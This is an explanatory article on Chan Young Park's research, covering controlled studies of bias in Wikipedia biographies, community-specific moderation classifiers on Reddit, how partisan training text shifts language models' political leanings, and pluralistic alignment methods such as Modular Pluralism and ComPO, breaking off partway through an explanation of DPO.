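# Chan Young Park's research from measuring social bias to aligning language models with many communities' values

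## Who is Chan Young Park, and what did her early work measure?

Chan Young Park is a computer scientist who studies how language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pick up social and political views from text, and how these models could serve groups with different values. She earned her first degrees at Yonsei University in South Korea and her PhD (2018 to 2024) at Carnegie Mellon University, where Yulia Tsvetkov advised her. She was then a postdoctoral researcher with Yejin Choi at the University of Washington, according to her staff profile, the UT Austin School of Information's *Chan Park*. She moved to Microsoft Research in March 2025, according to her CV. In August 2026 she joined the University of Texas at Austin as an assistant professor, according to the UT Austin School of Information's *Chan Young Park, Jiaxin Pei Add to iSchool’s Human-Centered AI Expertise*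 (2026). Nearly all her papers have several authors, and she was not the lead author on some.

A language model learns to predict words in large amounts of text, which enables it to write or sort text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, it learns from general material such as news, forums, books and Wikipedia. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task or style. Fine-tuning often produces a classifier, a model that assigns each text to a category, such as "hate speech" or "not hate speech".

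Researchers usually score classifiers by F1 rather than plain accuracy. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that belong in the category) with recall (the share of texts in the category that the classifier flagged): F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is usually written on a scale of 0 to 100. Macro F1 averages the score over the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

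Alignment means training or steering a model so that its behaviour fits human values and preferences. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If people disagree about which answers are better, a single reward model tends to learn something like the average of their preferences.

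Fairness and alignment are different questions, though they overlap. You can test a hate-speech classifier for fairness by checking whether it misses more insults against one group than against another, but this assumes a shared standard of what an insult is. Alignment involves deciding what that standard should be and whose standard to use. Park's studies of Wikipedia are about fairness. Her 2021 study of Reddit is closer to alignment, because the standard in it varies by community.

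### Matching one biography with another

Earlier researchers found that "football" and "league" appear far more often in Wikipedia biographies of men than of women. Editors may be leaving out women's football careers, or there may be more male professional footballers to write about. Comparing all men with all women cannot separate these explanations. *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios* (Field, Park and colleagues, 2020) instead builds a comparison group that resembles the target group in everything except the attribute under study. Anjalie Field led the work, which appeared at the Web Conference in 2022.

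The method relies on categories, the labels that Wikipedia's editors attach to each article. In a related study of LGBT people, Park used Tim Cook, the gay former chief of Apple, whose categories include Apple executives, American computer businesspeople and 21st-century American businesspeople. The algorithm turns this list into a vector of weights, in which a rare category counts for more than a common one. In the usual form of this weighting, called TF-IDF, a category's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of all articles to articles in that category. Among 444,045 biographies, a category of 10,000 people would weigh about 3.8 and a category of 50 about 9.1. The algorithm then computes the cosine similarity between Cook's vector and each candidate's, and picks the candidate with the highest similarity, in this case Steve Jobs.

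Cosine similarity tends to favour candidates with short category lists, so the researchers added a correction and tuned it until the chosen controls had as many categories, on average, as the target group. The two groups needed to be alike in aggregate, even if individual pairs were imperfect matches. This matters because Jobs is by far the more famous of the two men, and categories capture fame only indirectly, through labels such as "Brit Award winners".

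The 444,045 biographies were all the English Wikipedia articles on living people in March 2020, except stubs and very short articles. The comparison group was Americans whose articles had no race or ethnicity category. Tsvetkov (2022), in slides also titled *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, gave average article lengths before and after matching.

| Group | Length, group vs all unmarked Americans | Length, group vs matched Americans |
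| --- | --- | --- |
| African American | 902.0 vs 711.4 | 942.8 vs 955.5 |
| Asian American | 741.3 vs 711.4 | 795.6 vs 854.6 |
| Hispanic/Latinx American | 972.5 vs 711.4 | 1,017.4 vs 1,028.1 |

Matching reverses the direction of the difference in every row of the table. Articles on African Americans are 27% longer than the rest without matching, but about 1% shorter with it. After matching, articles on Asian Americans are about 7% shorter and exist in fewer languages than those of their matches (6.0 against 7.1). Matching also removes "season" and "League" from the words most typical of men's biographies and adds "wife".

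Although some comparisons point to neglect, articles on transgender women tend to have more edits and more language versions than their matches. Only 134 such articles remained after filtering. Articles on African American women are available in more languages than those on comparable unmarked American men, but in fewer than those on comparable unmarked American women.

Matching can also remove too much. Tsvetkov warned that race in the United States may be so closely tied to occupation, place and schooling that controlling for them hides part of the bias. A gap that remains after matching could come from careless editors, too little press coverage for editors to draw on, or barriers that kept people from the achievements an article would list. The researchers therefore proposed the method as a way to find articles that need improvement. Their work won the Wikimedia Foundation's 2023 research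 award. In the Allen School's *Wiki Win* (2023), Tsvetkov said the results also matter because developers train language models on Wikipedia, and the models are liable to absorb or amplify its biases.

### Verbs about LGBT people in three languages

Article length is a crude measure because two articles of equal length can leave very different impressions. In 1952 British authorities prosecuted the mathematician Alan Turing for being gay, and he underwent hormone injections. To describe his decision to have the injections, English Wikipedia used the verb "accepted", the Spanish edition used "chose", and the Russian edition used "preferred". Park, Yan and colleagues (2020) used this example in *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* to introduce a way to measure such differences at scale. Park shares first authorship with Xinru Yan and Field on the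 paper, which appeared at a 2021 conference.

They scored verbs on power, agency and sentiment. In "the firefighter rescued the boy", the firefighter has more power than the boy and controls his own actions, and the writer probably thinks well of him. For each language, the team took 300 frequent verbs in three newspaper contexts each, and three people judged each of the 900 examples. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.22 and 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the disagreement was between "neutral" and another label. If only opposite labels count as disagreement, pairs of annotators agreed 92.5% of the time.

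Translating English labels apparently can't replace annotating verbs in each language. For verbs that appeared in both sets, the English power label differed from the Spanish annotators' label 51.1% of the time and from the Russian annotators' label 37.6% of the time.

The team then trained a classifier on these judgements to label verbs outside the training data. They ran it on the biographies of 1,340 LGBT people who had articles in all three languages, and on those of their matched controls. The controls are necessary because Russian verbs might carry more negative connotations than English ones regardless of the subject. The final score is the average difference between each person and their match within the same language.

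English articles portrayed LGBT people significantly more positively than their matches on all three measures, while Russian articles portrayed them significantly more negatively on all three. The Spanish differences were also negative, but only the one for agency was significant. The comparison used the same 1,340 people in each language, so differences in who gets an article cannot explain the result. Nationality did not explain it either, since the pattern was nearly identical for Americans and non-Americans. Occupation mattered in Russian, where entertainers were portrayed almost neutrally, while politicians, scientists, activists and others were portrayed negatively.

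The classifier was weak, which limits how far this result can be trusted. Its best macro F1 scores on the three measures ranged from 41.8 to 51.8. Random errors should largely cancel over 1,340 pairs, but errors tied to a topic or sentence structure would not. In one such case from the paper, the English and Russian articles on the novelist Hugh Walpole both described Somerset Maugham's unkind portrait of him. The classifier marked the Russian sentence as negative but did not score the English one, because its grammatical subject was Walpole's reputation rather than Walpole. In another example, the difference was real but came from the choice of facts. The Russian article on the activist Cleve Jones described threats and an attack after he announced that he was HIV-positive, which the English article left out.

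Park, Yan and colleagues advised against drawing conclusions from the scores without reading the articles. They noted that the results are consistent with surveys of social acceptance, in which the United States ranked 21st of 174 countries and Russia 120th. With only three languages, this agreement is little more than suggestive. Park presented the study in June 2023 at a public showcase run by Wikimedia Research, and her abstract used similar wording, "signs of social biases".

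### Rules that differ from forum to forum

Wikipedia has one neutrality policy for all its articles, but Reddit sets only a basic minimum standard for its many thousands of forums, called subreddits. Volunteer moderators in each subreddit write and enforce their own rules. In *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) asked whether a classifier detects forbidden comments better when its input includes the community where they were posted.

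Park and her coauthors searched the 100,000 most popular subreddits for moderators' replies that named the broken rule, then recovered 20,137 deleted comments from an archive. For comparison, they added 31,875 comments from the same posts that had stayed up, for a total of 52,012 comments from 3,234 subreddits. They sorted the violations into nine types, including incivility, harassment, spam and wrong format. Only 55% of the removals were for incivility or hate speech, which most earlier research had focused on.

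One set of classifiers took as input either the comment alone or the comment with the earlier conversation, the subreddit's name, or both. The "community information" was only the subreddit's name, placed before the comment. A separate model took the comment and the text of a specific rule, and predicted whether the comment broke that rule. Such a model can show a user which rule was at issue, and can in principle handle rules that weren't in its training data.

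The best classifier reached a macro F1 of 78.64, which Park and colleagues describe as an improvement of nearly 50% over baselines without context. This is a relative gain, which implies a baseline F1 of about 53. It probably overstates how much knowing the community helps, because the baselines included two tools that weren't built to catch spam or bad formatting: Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, and a model trained only on incivility and hate speech. Perspective missed 42% of all violations, and the other model missed 34%. For incivility, where these tools came close to the comment-only classifier, adding the subreddit's name still raised F1 by 8.0 points.

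Seeing the forum's name helped the model most with harassment. In r/classicwow, a video game forum, a user called someone a "stupid idiot", and the comment-only model labelled this harassment. But the forum had no separate harassment rule, so its moderators removed such comments under the civility rule, and the model that saw the name got this right. Of the 154 false alarms for harassment that the name corrected, 106 were incivility mistaken for harassment. So part of the gain comes from learning which rule a forum's moderators cite, not from disagreement between forums about what is acceptable.

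Still, the design differs from the Wikipedia work in a way that matters for everything Park did later, including the prize-winning paper on political bias for which she is best known, published two years afterward. The correct label for a comment is whatever that community's moderators decided, so the same words can have different correct labels in two communities. This introduces a problem that the Wikipedia studies did not have. Moderators have biases and overlook things, as Park and her coauthors acknowledge, and a model that predicts moderators' decisions well has not necessarily learned what the forum's members want.

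### Park's own account

In her undated *Research Statement*, which cites work from November 2023, Park argues that current models fall short because developers optimise them to give "the most average responses for the most average person". She gives the example of a traveller who asks what precautions to take in Saudi Arabia, because a good answer depends on the traveller's gender, sexuality, age and background.

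Park describes three parallel lines of work. The first measures social bias, and includes the Wikipedia studies and the 2023 paper on political views in language models. The second builds social context into models. It includes the Reddit study and a classifier that takes a description of the writer and reader into account, since "go get it girl" may encourage a woman but mock a man. The third uses language models to study society. For a 2022 paper, Park and her co-authors analysed 34 million tweets from the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 and found that positive emotions such as hope were more closely tied to the movement than anger was. The statement also mentions an experiment, then under way, in training models on the upvotes of different subreddits.

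Her thesis, *Socioculturally Aware Language Technologies* (2025), is dated December 2024 and went online the following March. In the abstract she argues that language models overlook the social context of language, and sets out to add it at the levels of culture, community and person. She lists better performance, fairness and generalisation as aims, but not alignment. By August 2026 she was making much the same criticism in terms of alignment. She told the UT Austin School of Information that "there is no average human", and that most alignment today nonetheless works towards the preferences of an "average" human.

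## How do language models pick up political views, and can clean data prevent it?

In the Reddit study, moderators supplied the standard that a classifier had to learn. But developers build classifiers on pretrained language models, and the pretraining text may already have tilted those models towards one side's standards. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) traces political views from training text into language models and then into classifiers' decisions. Shangbin Feng of the University of Washington led the work, with Park, Yuhan Liu and Tsvetkov as coauthors. The paper won a Best Paper Award at the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology.

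### Placing a model on the political compass

The political compass test is an online questionnaire of 62 statements, such as "the rich are too highly taxed". People answer each one with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers give an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative).

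Feng and colleagues needed two ways to turn a model's output into these answers. Models like BERT and RoBERTa fill in blanks, so the team followed each statement with "I ___ with this statement" and took the ten most probable words for the blank. They separately added up the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "endorse" and of words such as "disagree" and "oppose". The larger total determined whether the answer was agreement or disagreement, and a gap above 0.3 made it strong. For example, totals of 0.7 for agreement and 0.3 for disagreement would count as "strongly agree".

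Models like GPT-2 and ChatGPT write text instead. The team had them reply to each statement several times, and a separate classifier judged whether each reply agreed. They discarded replies the classifier was unsure about and averaged the rest. In a manual check of 110 replies, 80 took a clear stance, and the classifier was right about 97% of those.

The 14 models fell in all four quarters of the political compass. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were the most left-wing and libertarian, and Meta's LLaMA was the most right-wing and authoritarian, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI language models are rife with different political biases* (2023). On average, the models were further from the centre on social questions (2.97 points) than on economic ones (0.87). BERT and its relatives were more socially conservative than the GPT models. The researchers suggest this is because books made up much of the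 older models' training text, while newer models learned mostly from the web, but this is a guess. Park told MIT Technology Review that outsiders can't know why the models differ, because companies don't share the details of their data and methods.

### Training on partisan text

To test whether text causes a political leaning, Feng and colleagues continued pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2 on one partisan corpus at a time. They built six corpora, with left, centre and right versions for both news and Reddit. They sorted the news articles using ratings from the website AllSides, and the Reddit posts using an earlier list of left- and right-leaning subreddits, with non-political subreddits as the centre. They used established media sources because they wanted to know whether text that isn't overtly hateful or toxic can still lead to biased classifiers. They also removed text that a hate speech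 classifier flagged, to avoid building hateful models. Park and colleagues later reused the corpora to build community models.

The partisan text shifted the models, generally in the expected direction. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on the social axis and 0.61 on the economic axis, while news moved it by 0.64 and 0.90.

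The team also split the corpora at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump took office. Models trained on text from after that date usually ended up further from the centre, which the team attributes to growing polarisation. The later corpora were also larger (for example, 558,125 left-leaning Reddit posts, against 237,525 in the earlier period), so size may explain some of the difference, but probably not much, because longer training on more partisan text did not push RoBERTa close to 10 or −10. The team had worried that such training would be an easy way to build an extremist model, and warned that other methods might still work.

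*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) casts some doubt on whether the politics of the training data causes a model's political views to shift. In its experiments, fine-tuning changed models' compass scores, but the political content of the fine-tuning data made no distinct difference. Some of the smaller shifts in the 2023 paper could therefore come from further training of any kind, though a six-point move towards the politics of the text is harder to explain that way.

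### From political leaning to hate speech detection

The third step tested whether a model's political leaning affects practical tasks such as moderation, where it never has to state a political opinion. The team fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions on two hate speech datasets and one misinformation dataset, using the same labelled examples and settings for each model.

Overall performance on hate speech barely changed, as measured by balanced accuracy, which averages a classifier's accuracy over the categories. On the first hate speech dataset, the original RoBERTa and its four partisan versions all scored between 88.34 and 88.78. Scores on misinformation varied more, from 86.01 for the right-leaning Reddit model to 88.80 for the original RoBERTa.

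The paper's main evidence of unfairness is a breakdown by the group that the hate speech targeted.

| Target of hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black people | 89.93 | 89.84 | 88.81 | 88.03 |
| Muslims | 89.98 | 89.90 | 88.68 | 89.26 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 89.96 | 88.91 | 88.43 |
| Jews | 89.85 | 89.50 | 89.74 | 89.00 |
| Asian people | 91.55 | 90.66 | 90.62 | 89.72 |
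| Latinx people | 91.28 | 91.15 | 89.97 | 89.31 |
| Women | 86.81 | 87.42 | 86.44 | 86.03 |
| Christians | 87.82 | 87.65 | 89.62 | 87.65 |
| Men | 85.63 | 86.20 | 86.93 | 83.69 |
| White people | 86.22 | 85.13 | 86.35 | 86.86 |

A left-leaning model has the best score in the first seven rows, and a right-leaning model in the last three. But the gap between best and worst is under two points in every row except men. The right-leaning Reddit model is the best of the four on hate speech against white people but the worst on hate speech against men. The target matters more than the training text, since every model did better on hate speech against Asian people than on hate speech against men, by 3.7 to 6.0 points.

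In the appendix, a right-leaning model had the highest recall for five of the first seven groups in the table. The right-leaning Reddit model caught 87.39% of the hate speech against Black people, compared with 84.67% for the left-leaning news model. Its precision was lower (76.37 against 82.44), meaning that more of the comments it flagged were harmless. These recall figures complicate MIT Technology Review's report that models trained on left-wing data were "more sensitive" to hate speech against minorities, which sounds as if the others missed more of it. Hate speech against Christians fits the usual summary of this result better, since the right-leaning models caught 81.69% and 79.44% of it and both left-leaning models caught 74.08%. The combined score doesn't show whether a model would lead a forum to delete harmless comments about a group or to leave abuse up.

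Feng and colleagues found that left-leaning models were stricter about misinformation from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, while right-leaning models did the reverse. The left-leaning news model scored 93.10 on Fox News and 96.30 on National Review, but 87.57 on CNN and 86.08 on the New York Times. The right-leaning Washington Times was an exception, at 82.35. Some outlets probably had few test items, since one precision figure for National Review, 81.82, is what nine correct out of eleven would give.

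Another limitation is the age and size of the retrained models. Ruibo Liu, a DeepMind researcher who was not on the team, told MIT Technology Review that he would like to see whether the conclusions hold for the latest ones. Later researchers have tried telling a larger model to answer as a person with certain politics, which takes less computing than retraining. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B became more sensitive to hate speech against their assigned side, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B flagged more of everything when it played a left-leaning person. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025) found almost no effect on hateful content that combines text and images, and called for a direct comparison with political pretraining. Role-playing may work quite differently from training,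 so neither result settles whether the 2023 finding extends to current models.

### Combining models with different leanings

Feng and colleagues suggested making use of the differences by combining the classifiers with different leanings into a "partisan ensemble" that makes one decision. Its balanced accuracy on the first hate speech dataset was 90.21, compared with 88.78 for the best single partisan model. It also scored higher on the second (91.84 against 90.19) and on misinformation (90.88 against 88.61).

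The authors attribute the ensemble's improvement to its variety of political perspectives, but the experiment can't show that. Combining several separately trained classifiers usually raises accuracy even if they have the same politics, because their errors partly cancel. A fair control would be an ensemble of four models trained on politically similar text, or four copies of RoBERTa that differ only in their random starting points. Neither the main results nor the appendices include one. The ensemble also takes more computing power to run and, as the authors note, may need people to settle disagreements between its members.

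Their other proposal, "strategic pretraining", is to choose the extra text to suit the task. To detect hate speech from white supremacists, for example, a developer could continue pretraining a model on text from communities that criticise white supremacy.

### The filtering dilemma

Both proposals leave political opinions in the training data. Feng, Park and Tsvetkov (2023) argued in a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that filtering them out would lead to "censorship and exclusion from political participation", but that keeping them "inevitably leads to unfairness". They concluded that no language model can be entirely free of social bias.

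Park also told MIT Technology Review, "We believe no language model can be entirely free from political biases". She was disagreeing with OpenAI, which had written that any political biases left after its training process "are bugs, not features". She wanted companies to be more aware of how the biases affect their products, because "there is no fairness without awareness". Soroush Vosoughi of Dartmouth College, who was not involved in the study, said that cleaning the data would not be enough, because it is very hard to remove biases from a vast dataset and models tend to reveal even slight ones.

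The experiments support part of this argument. Political leanings remained even though the team had already applied a toxicity filter, so such a filter doesn't remove them. But the experiments don't show that unfairness is inevitable. The classifiers in the third step used only left- and right-leaning text, so the study didn't test how a classifier would behave after training on a deliberately balanced mixture, or on text without political opinion. The claim that "no language model" can avoid unfairness is also much broader than experiments on a few models can establish, and it depends partly on a philosophical case against neutrality.

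"Censorship" may also be too strong a word, since people can still publish posts that a developer leaves out of a training set. Exclusion is a more serious worry, because if a filter removes one group's arguments more often than another's, the model will represent that group less well.

### How stable is a measured leaning?

All of this assumes that a questionnaire can measure a model's politics. The 2023 paper acknowledges that the compass test centres on Western debates, and that critics find its statements vague, its scoring unclear and its design biased towards libertarian answers. In response, the paper says that its method works with any questionnaire and that another, the 8 values test, gave similar results.

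Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, raised a different objection, that a model's answers depend on how the test is given. When they gave it to ten models without requiring a choice, four never chose an option. When they did require one, small changes in wording moved the scores. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" the statements, and −3.2 and −4.4 when asked to "state" its opinion. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. When GPT-3.5 wrote free text instead of choosing an option, it switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements.

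This criticism applies less to Feng and colleagues' 2023 paper than to most. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 12 earlier papers that gave models the test. Only two let models answer freely and only two tested different wordings. The 2023 paper did both, and found the models "moderately stable". But GPT-2, one of the two models the team retrained, was the least stable of those it checked. The average shifts of 0.6 to 1.6 points are also smaller than the shift that changing one verb produced in GPT-3.5. The team used the same wording before and after training, so wording can't have created the shifts by itself, but another wording might have given different ones. The classifier results don't have this weakness, because they depend on which corpus a model received and not on its compass score.

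Later studies mostly agree that current models lean left, but agree less on how far. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through a four-stage role play, and seven leaned left. No model's score moved more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale between the first and last stages. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported a Washington Post test in which 80% of the answers from OpenAI's model presented only left-leaning arguments. The newspaper got fairly stable results when it repeated each question five times, though OpenAI said it could not reproduce them.

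The choice of questions matters more than repetition. According to *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), models look left-wing on abstract principles but centrist or centre-right on Swiss referendums. The paper's preferred explanation is that models reject more proposals of every kind once the trade-offs are explicit, which looks conservative because the left campaigns for change more often. If so, a single score can conflate a political view with a general tendency to reject proposals.

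### Pretraining or human feedback?

RoBERTa and GPT-2 never went through the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. That training usually includes instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good replies, followed by training on human preferences. In August 2023, Park told the Washington Post that such training may have pushed ChatGPT towards liberal answers on social issues by rewarding answers without hateful language, according to the Asia Business Daily's *"ChatGPT is Left-Leaning"* (2023).

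Several later studies compared models before and after this stage. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that instruction tuning moved all three open model families it tested to the left. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that three base models, which had only been pretrained, gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while their instruction-tuned versions were as consistent as strong partisans. It concludes that later training introduces or greatly amplifies the partisan pattern.

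In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) challenge the assumption that bias comes from pretraining data, and cite the 2023 paper as an example of that assumption. They described conflicts between two countries to the base and chat versions of seven models and asked which side had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no significant preference on China, but the chat version favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1. Later training moved six of the seven models in the direction associated with their developer's country or region. The sample is small, and the study measured bias between countries rather than between left and right. Bladon and Bent accept that base models may have leanings that their questions don't bring out.

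The best evidence that models pick up political views during pretraining comes from Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. They sampled the training data of three open models and found 1.7 to 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. They also compared the stances in the data with the models' answers on eight issues, such as migration and welfare. For the base version of OLMo 3, the correlation was already 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match, and later training raised it only slightly. More heavily filtered datasets also leaned left, so ordinary cleaning had not removed the slant.

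These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each is based on only eight issues. The pretraining datasets are also so similar (0.96 on average) that a model would probably match a dataset it had never trained on about as well as its own. As Ceron and colleagues say, the result doesn't establish that changing the data would change the model.

The two sets of findings can both be true. Pretraining may give a model a wide range of views with a mild tilt, and later training may then narrow the range and strengthen the tilt. The data that Ceron and colleagues examined fits this account, since the later-stage datasets contained less political text than the pretraining data but were more lopsided. If so, a developer who perfectly balanced the pretraining text could still end up with a partisan chatbot.

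Later training doesn't reliably give a model the politics its developers want, either. In the test Schaul reported, Google's Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. But Arya, which the right-wing social media site Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

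## How can a model represent communities that disagree?

The 2023 study used the six collections of partisan text to help show how political views get into a model. In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), which Feng led and on which Park is fifth of seven authors, many of the same researchers used the collections to make a chatbot represent more views. The paper extends the idea behind the partisan ensemble from classifiers to written answers. The team fine-tuned six copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, each on one of the collections. Each copy is a community model, meant to reflect the outlook of the people who wrote its text.

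The wider goal is pluralistic alignment, which aims to reflect several differing sets of values instead of one average preference. The team took its three versions of this goal from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* by Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024):

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population agrees with it.
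- A steerable model takes the view that the user requests, such as that of a party, a culture or a school of ethics, and answers consistently with it.
- A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 47% of the population would say yes, the model says yes 47% of the time.

Sorensen and colleagues point out a weakness in each approach. Overton answers can create false balance if they present a fringe view as equal to a widely held one. Steering a model by a broad label can reduce a group to a stereotype. A distributional model repeats harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are, and it's unclear which population a general chatbot should match.

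### Six small models advising a large one

In Modular Pluralism, each community model writes a comment on the user's question. For an Overton answer, the main model (ChatGPT, for example) receives the question with all six comments and writes one reply that draws on them. For a steerable answer, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested view and uses that comment as a guide. The main model needs no retraining, so the method can work with commercial models, as long as users can see the models' word probabilities.

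To give a distributional answer, the main model reads one comment at a time and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The system averages these probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population. Suppose three groups make up 30%, 30% and 40% of a country, and the main model assigns "agree" a probability of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 after reading their respective comments. The weighted average is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.47, which means the system estimates that the country is almost evenly split. A system that gave only the most likely answer would output "disagree".

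The team tested Overton answers on a dataset that lists the values at stake in various situations. A classifier checked how many of those values each reply expressed. Modular Pluralism raised this coverage by 68.5% on average, but from a low base. In one comparison, adding community models for world cultures raised coverage from 15% to 25% with LLaMA2-13B as the main model, and from 29% to 38% with ChatGPT. The gains in steering were smaller. On US survey questions, ChatGPT gave a requested group's most common answer 56.4% of the time with the community models, up from 53.1% without them. Steering improved most when the group was a political party, as one would expect given the political training text.

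On average, the final replies reflected only 51.2% of the community models' comments. About a third of the sentences in the replies contained something that no community model had contributed. Comments from the Reddit models were reflected more often (57.7%) than those from the news models (44.7%), while the rates for left, centre and right were about equal. The main model therefore still determines much of what the user reads, even though the method is meant to correct its averaged preferences.

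The origin of the training text matters too, and the news and Reddit text is mostly American or Western. The team compared the system's answers with international opinion surveys using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Compared with using the main model alone, the distance shrank by 25.8% for the United States but only 9.3% for Nigeria. The Nigerian figure is an average, and with the base version of LLaMA2-13B the distance grew from 0.274 to 0.296. When the team added a community model trained on descriptions of African culture, the distance for Nigeria and Kenya fell by 6.7%.

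### Does it beat a simple prompt?

Telling the main model to reflect diverse values takes far fewer resources than Modular Pluralism. It worked less well in the 2024 experiments, but better in most later tests.

Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) built *VITAL*, a benchmark of health questions on which people disagree, such as whether to refuse a vaccine. They tested the chat versions of eight main models, and all eight covered more values with a simple prompt than with Modular Pluralism. ChatGPT, for example, scored 32.2% with the prompt and 18.1% with Modular Pluralism. Part of this gap comes from length. Replies are scored sentence by sentence, so a longer reply has more chances to match a value, and ChatGPT's replies averaged 11.6 sentences with the prompt and 5.2 with Modular Pluralism. But Modular Pluralism also had a low win rate when people and GPT-4 compared pairs of replies.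 It did better at matching the spread of a population's answers, and sometimes came first.

On the benchmark, the community models' comments together covered 47.8% of the values, while the final replies covered only 15% to 25%. Length matters here too, since six comments are longer than one reply, but a lot of variety seems to disappear when the main model condenses them. Shetty and colleagues also tried six copies of Mistral-7B that simply played health-related roles. Their comments covered 44.2% of the values, nearly as much, so fine-tuning on community text seems hard to justify for health questions.

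Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, replaced the community models with six personas that a language model invents for each case. They report that six of seven main models covered more values on their own than with Modular Pluralism. However, these figures are identical to those in *VITAL*, which shares two authors with the paper. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) reuse the figures in *VISPA* for a newer method, so the three papers together provide roughly one test of Modular Pluralism on health.

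Zhong and colleagues reran Modular Pluralism on its original test cases, with LLaMA2-13B as the main model. It covered 22.2% of the values, compared with 30.0% for the personas. I would not put much weight on this rerun because its distance from human answers was 0.56, while the original team reported 0.22 and 0.30 on two datasets with the same main model.

A separate team got a more favourable result with a newer main model. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) combined six community models with Qwen3-14B, and this system tied with a prompted GPT-5.4 at 39.2 points for coverage. They also trained a three-billion-parameter model directly to give distinct views, and it scored 46.7. On a benchmark less like its training data, though, the small model scored 0.359, below Modular Pluralism's 0.389. Modular Pluralism may therefore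 depend heavily on how well the main model summarises, although the tests differ too much to compare these scores directly with the earlier ones.

### Learning norms from upvotes

A community model learns from all of a group's text, including posts that most members dislike. Park co-led two papers that instead use votes, which are better evidence of what a community approves of.

Her 2021 Reddit study relied on rules that moderators enforce, but most norms are unwritten. In *VALUESCOPE*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to measure unwritten norms in 13 subreddits on gender, politics, science and finance. They had a language model rewrite each comment at five levels of one norm, such as formality, while keeping the content the same. Comparing the votes for existing formal and casual comments would be misleading, because the two kinds may also differ in content or timing.

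A classifier then scores each version for formality, and a second model, trained on the subreddit's real votes, predicts each version's upvotes minus downvotes. In the paper's example, "ty!" has a formality of 0.2 and a predicted score of 2, while "thank you" has a formality of 0.4 and a predicted score of 5. Both express gratitude in the same thread at the same time, so the method attributes the three extra points to the 0.2 increase in formality. Repeating this for many comments gives a curve showing which level of formality the subreddit likes best.

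The curves look plausible. The forum r/askscience prefers supportive comments more strongly than its parody, r/shittyaskscience, does. In politics forums, predicted scores barely change between neutral and formal comments but drop steeply as comments become casual. People who post in both r/wallstreetbets and r/stocks are more polite and formal in r/stocks, which suggests that a forum's norms don't just reflect the kind of person it attracts.

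But nobody voted on the rewritten comments, so their scores are predictions. The vote predictor picks the more popular of two real comments 73.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and it may do worse on machine-written text. Reviewers who knew the forums judged 71% of the rewrites suitable to post, compared with 91% of the originals, so a low predicted score could partly reflect awkward writing.

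### Training on each forum's preferences

ValueScope describes what a community likes, and ComPO (Community Preference Optimization) trains a model to write the kind of responses that community likes. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) collected about 1.37 million training pairs of comments from 187 subreddits for *ComPO*. Both comments in a pair answer the same post. The preferred one was posted later but got at least twice as many upvotes, so its lead doesn't come from having had more time to collect votes.

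Ordinary preference training would learn from these pairs what Reddit users like in general. ComPO puts the subreddit's name in front of each question, as the 2021 classifiers did with comments, so the model can learn that two forums prefer different answers to the same question. In mathematical terms, it learns p(answer | question, community) instead of p(answer | question). The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, DPO adjusts the model to increase

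log [p(A) / p₀(A)] − log [p(B) / p₀(B)],

where p₀ is the probability that the model gave each answer before this stage. The difference grows when A becomes more likely than it was, or B less likely.

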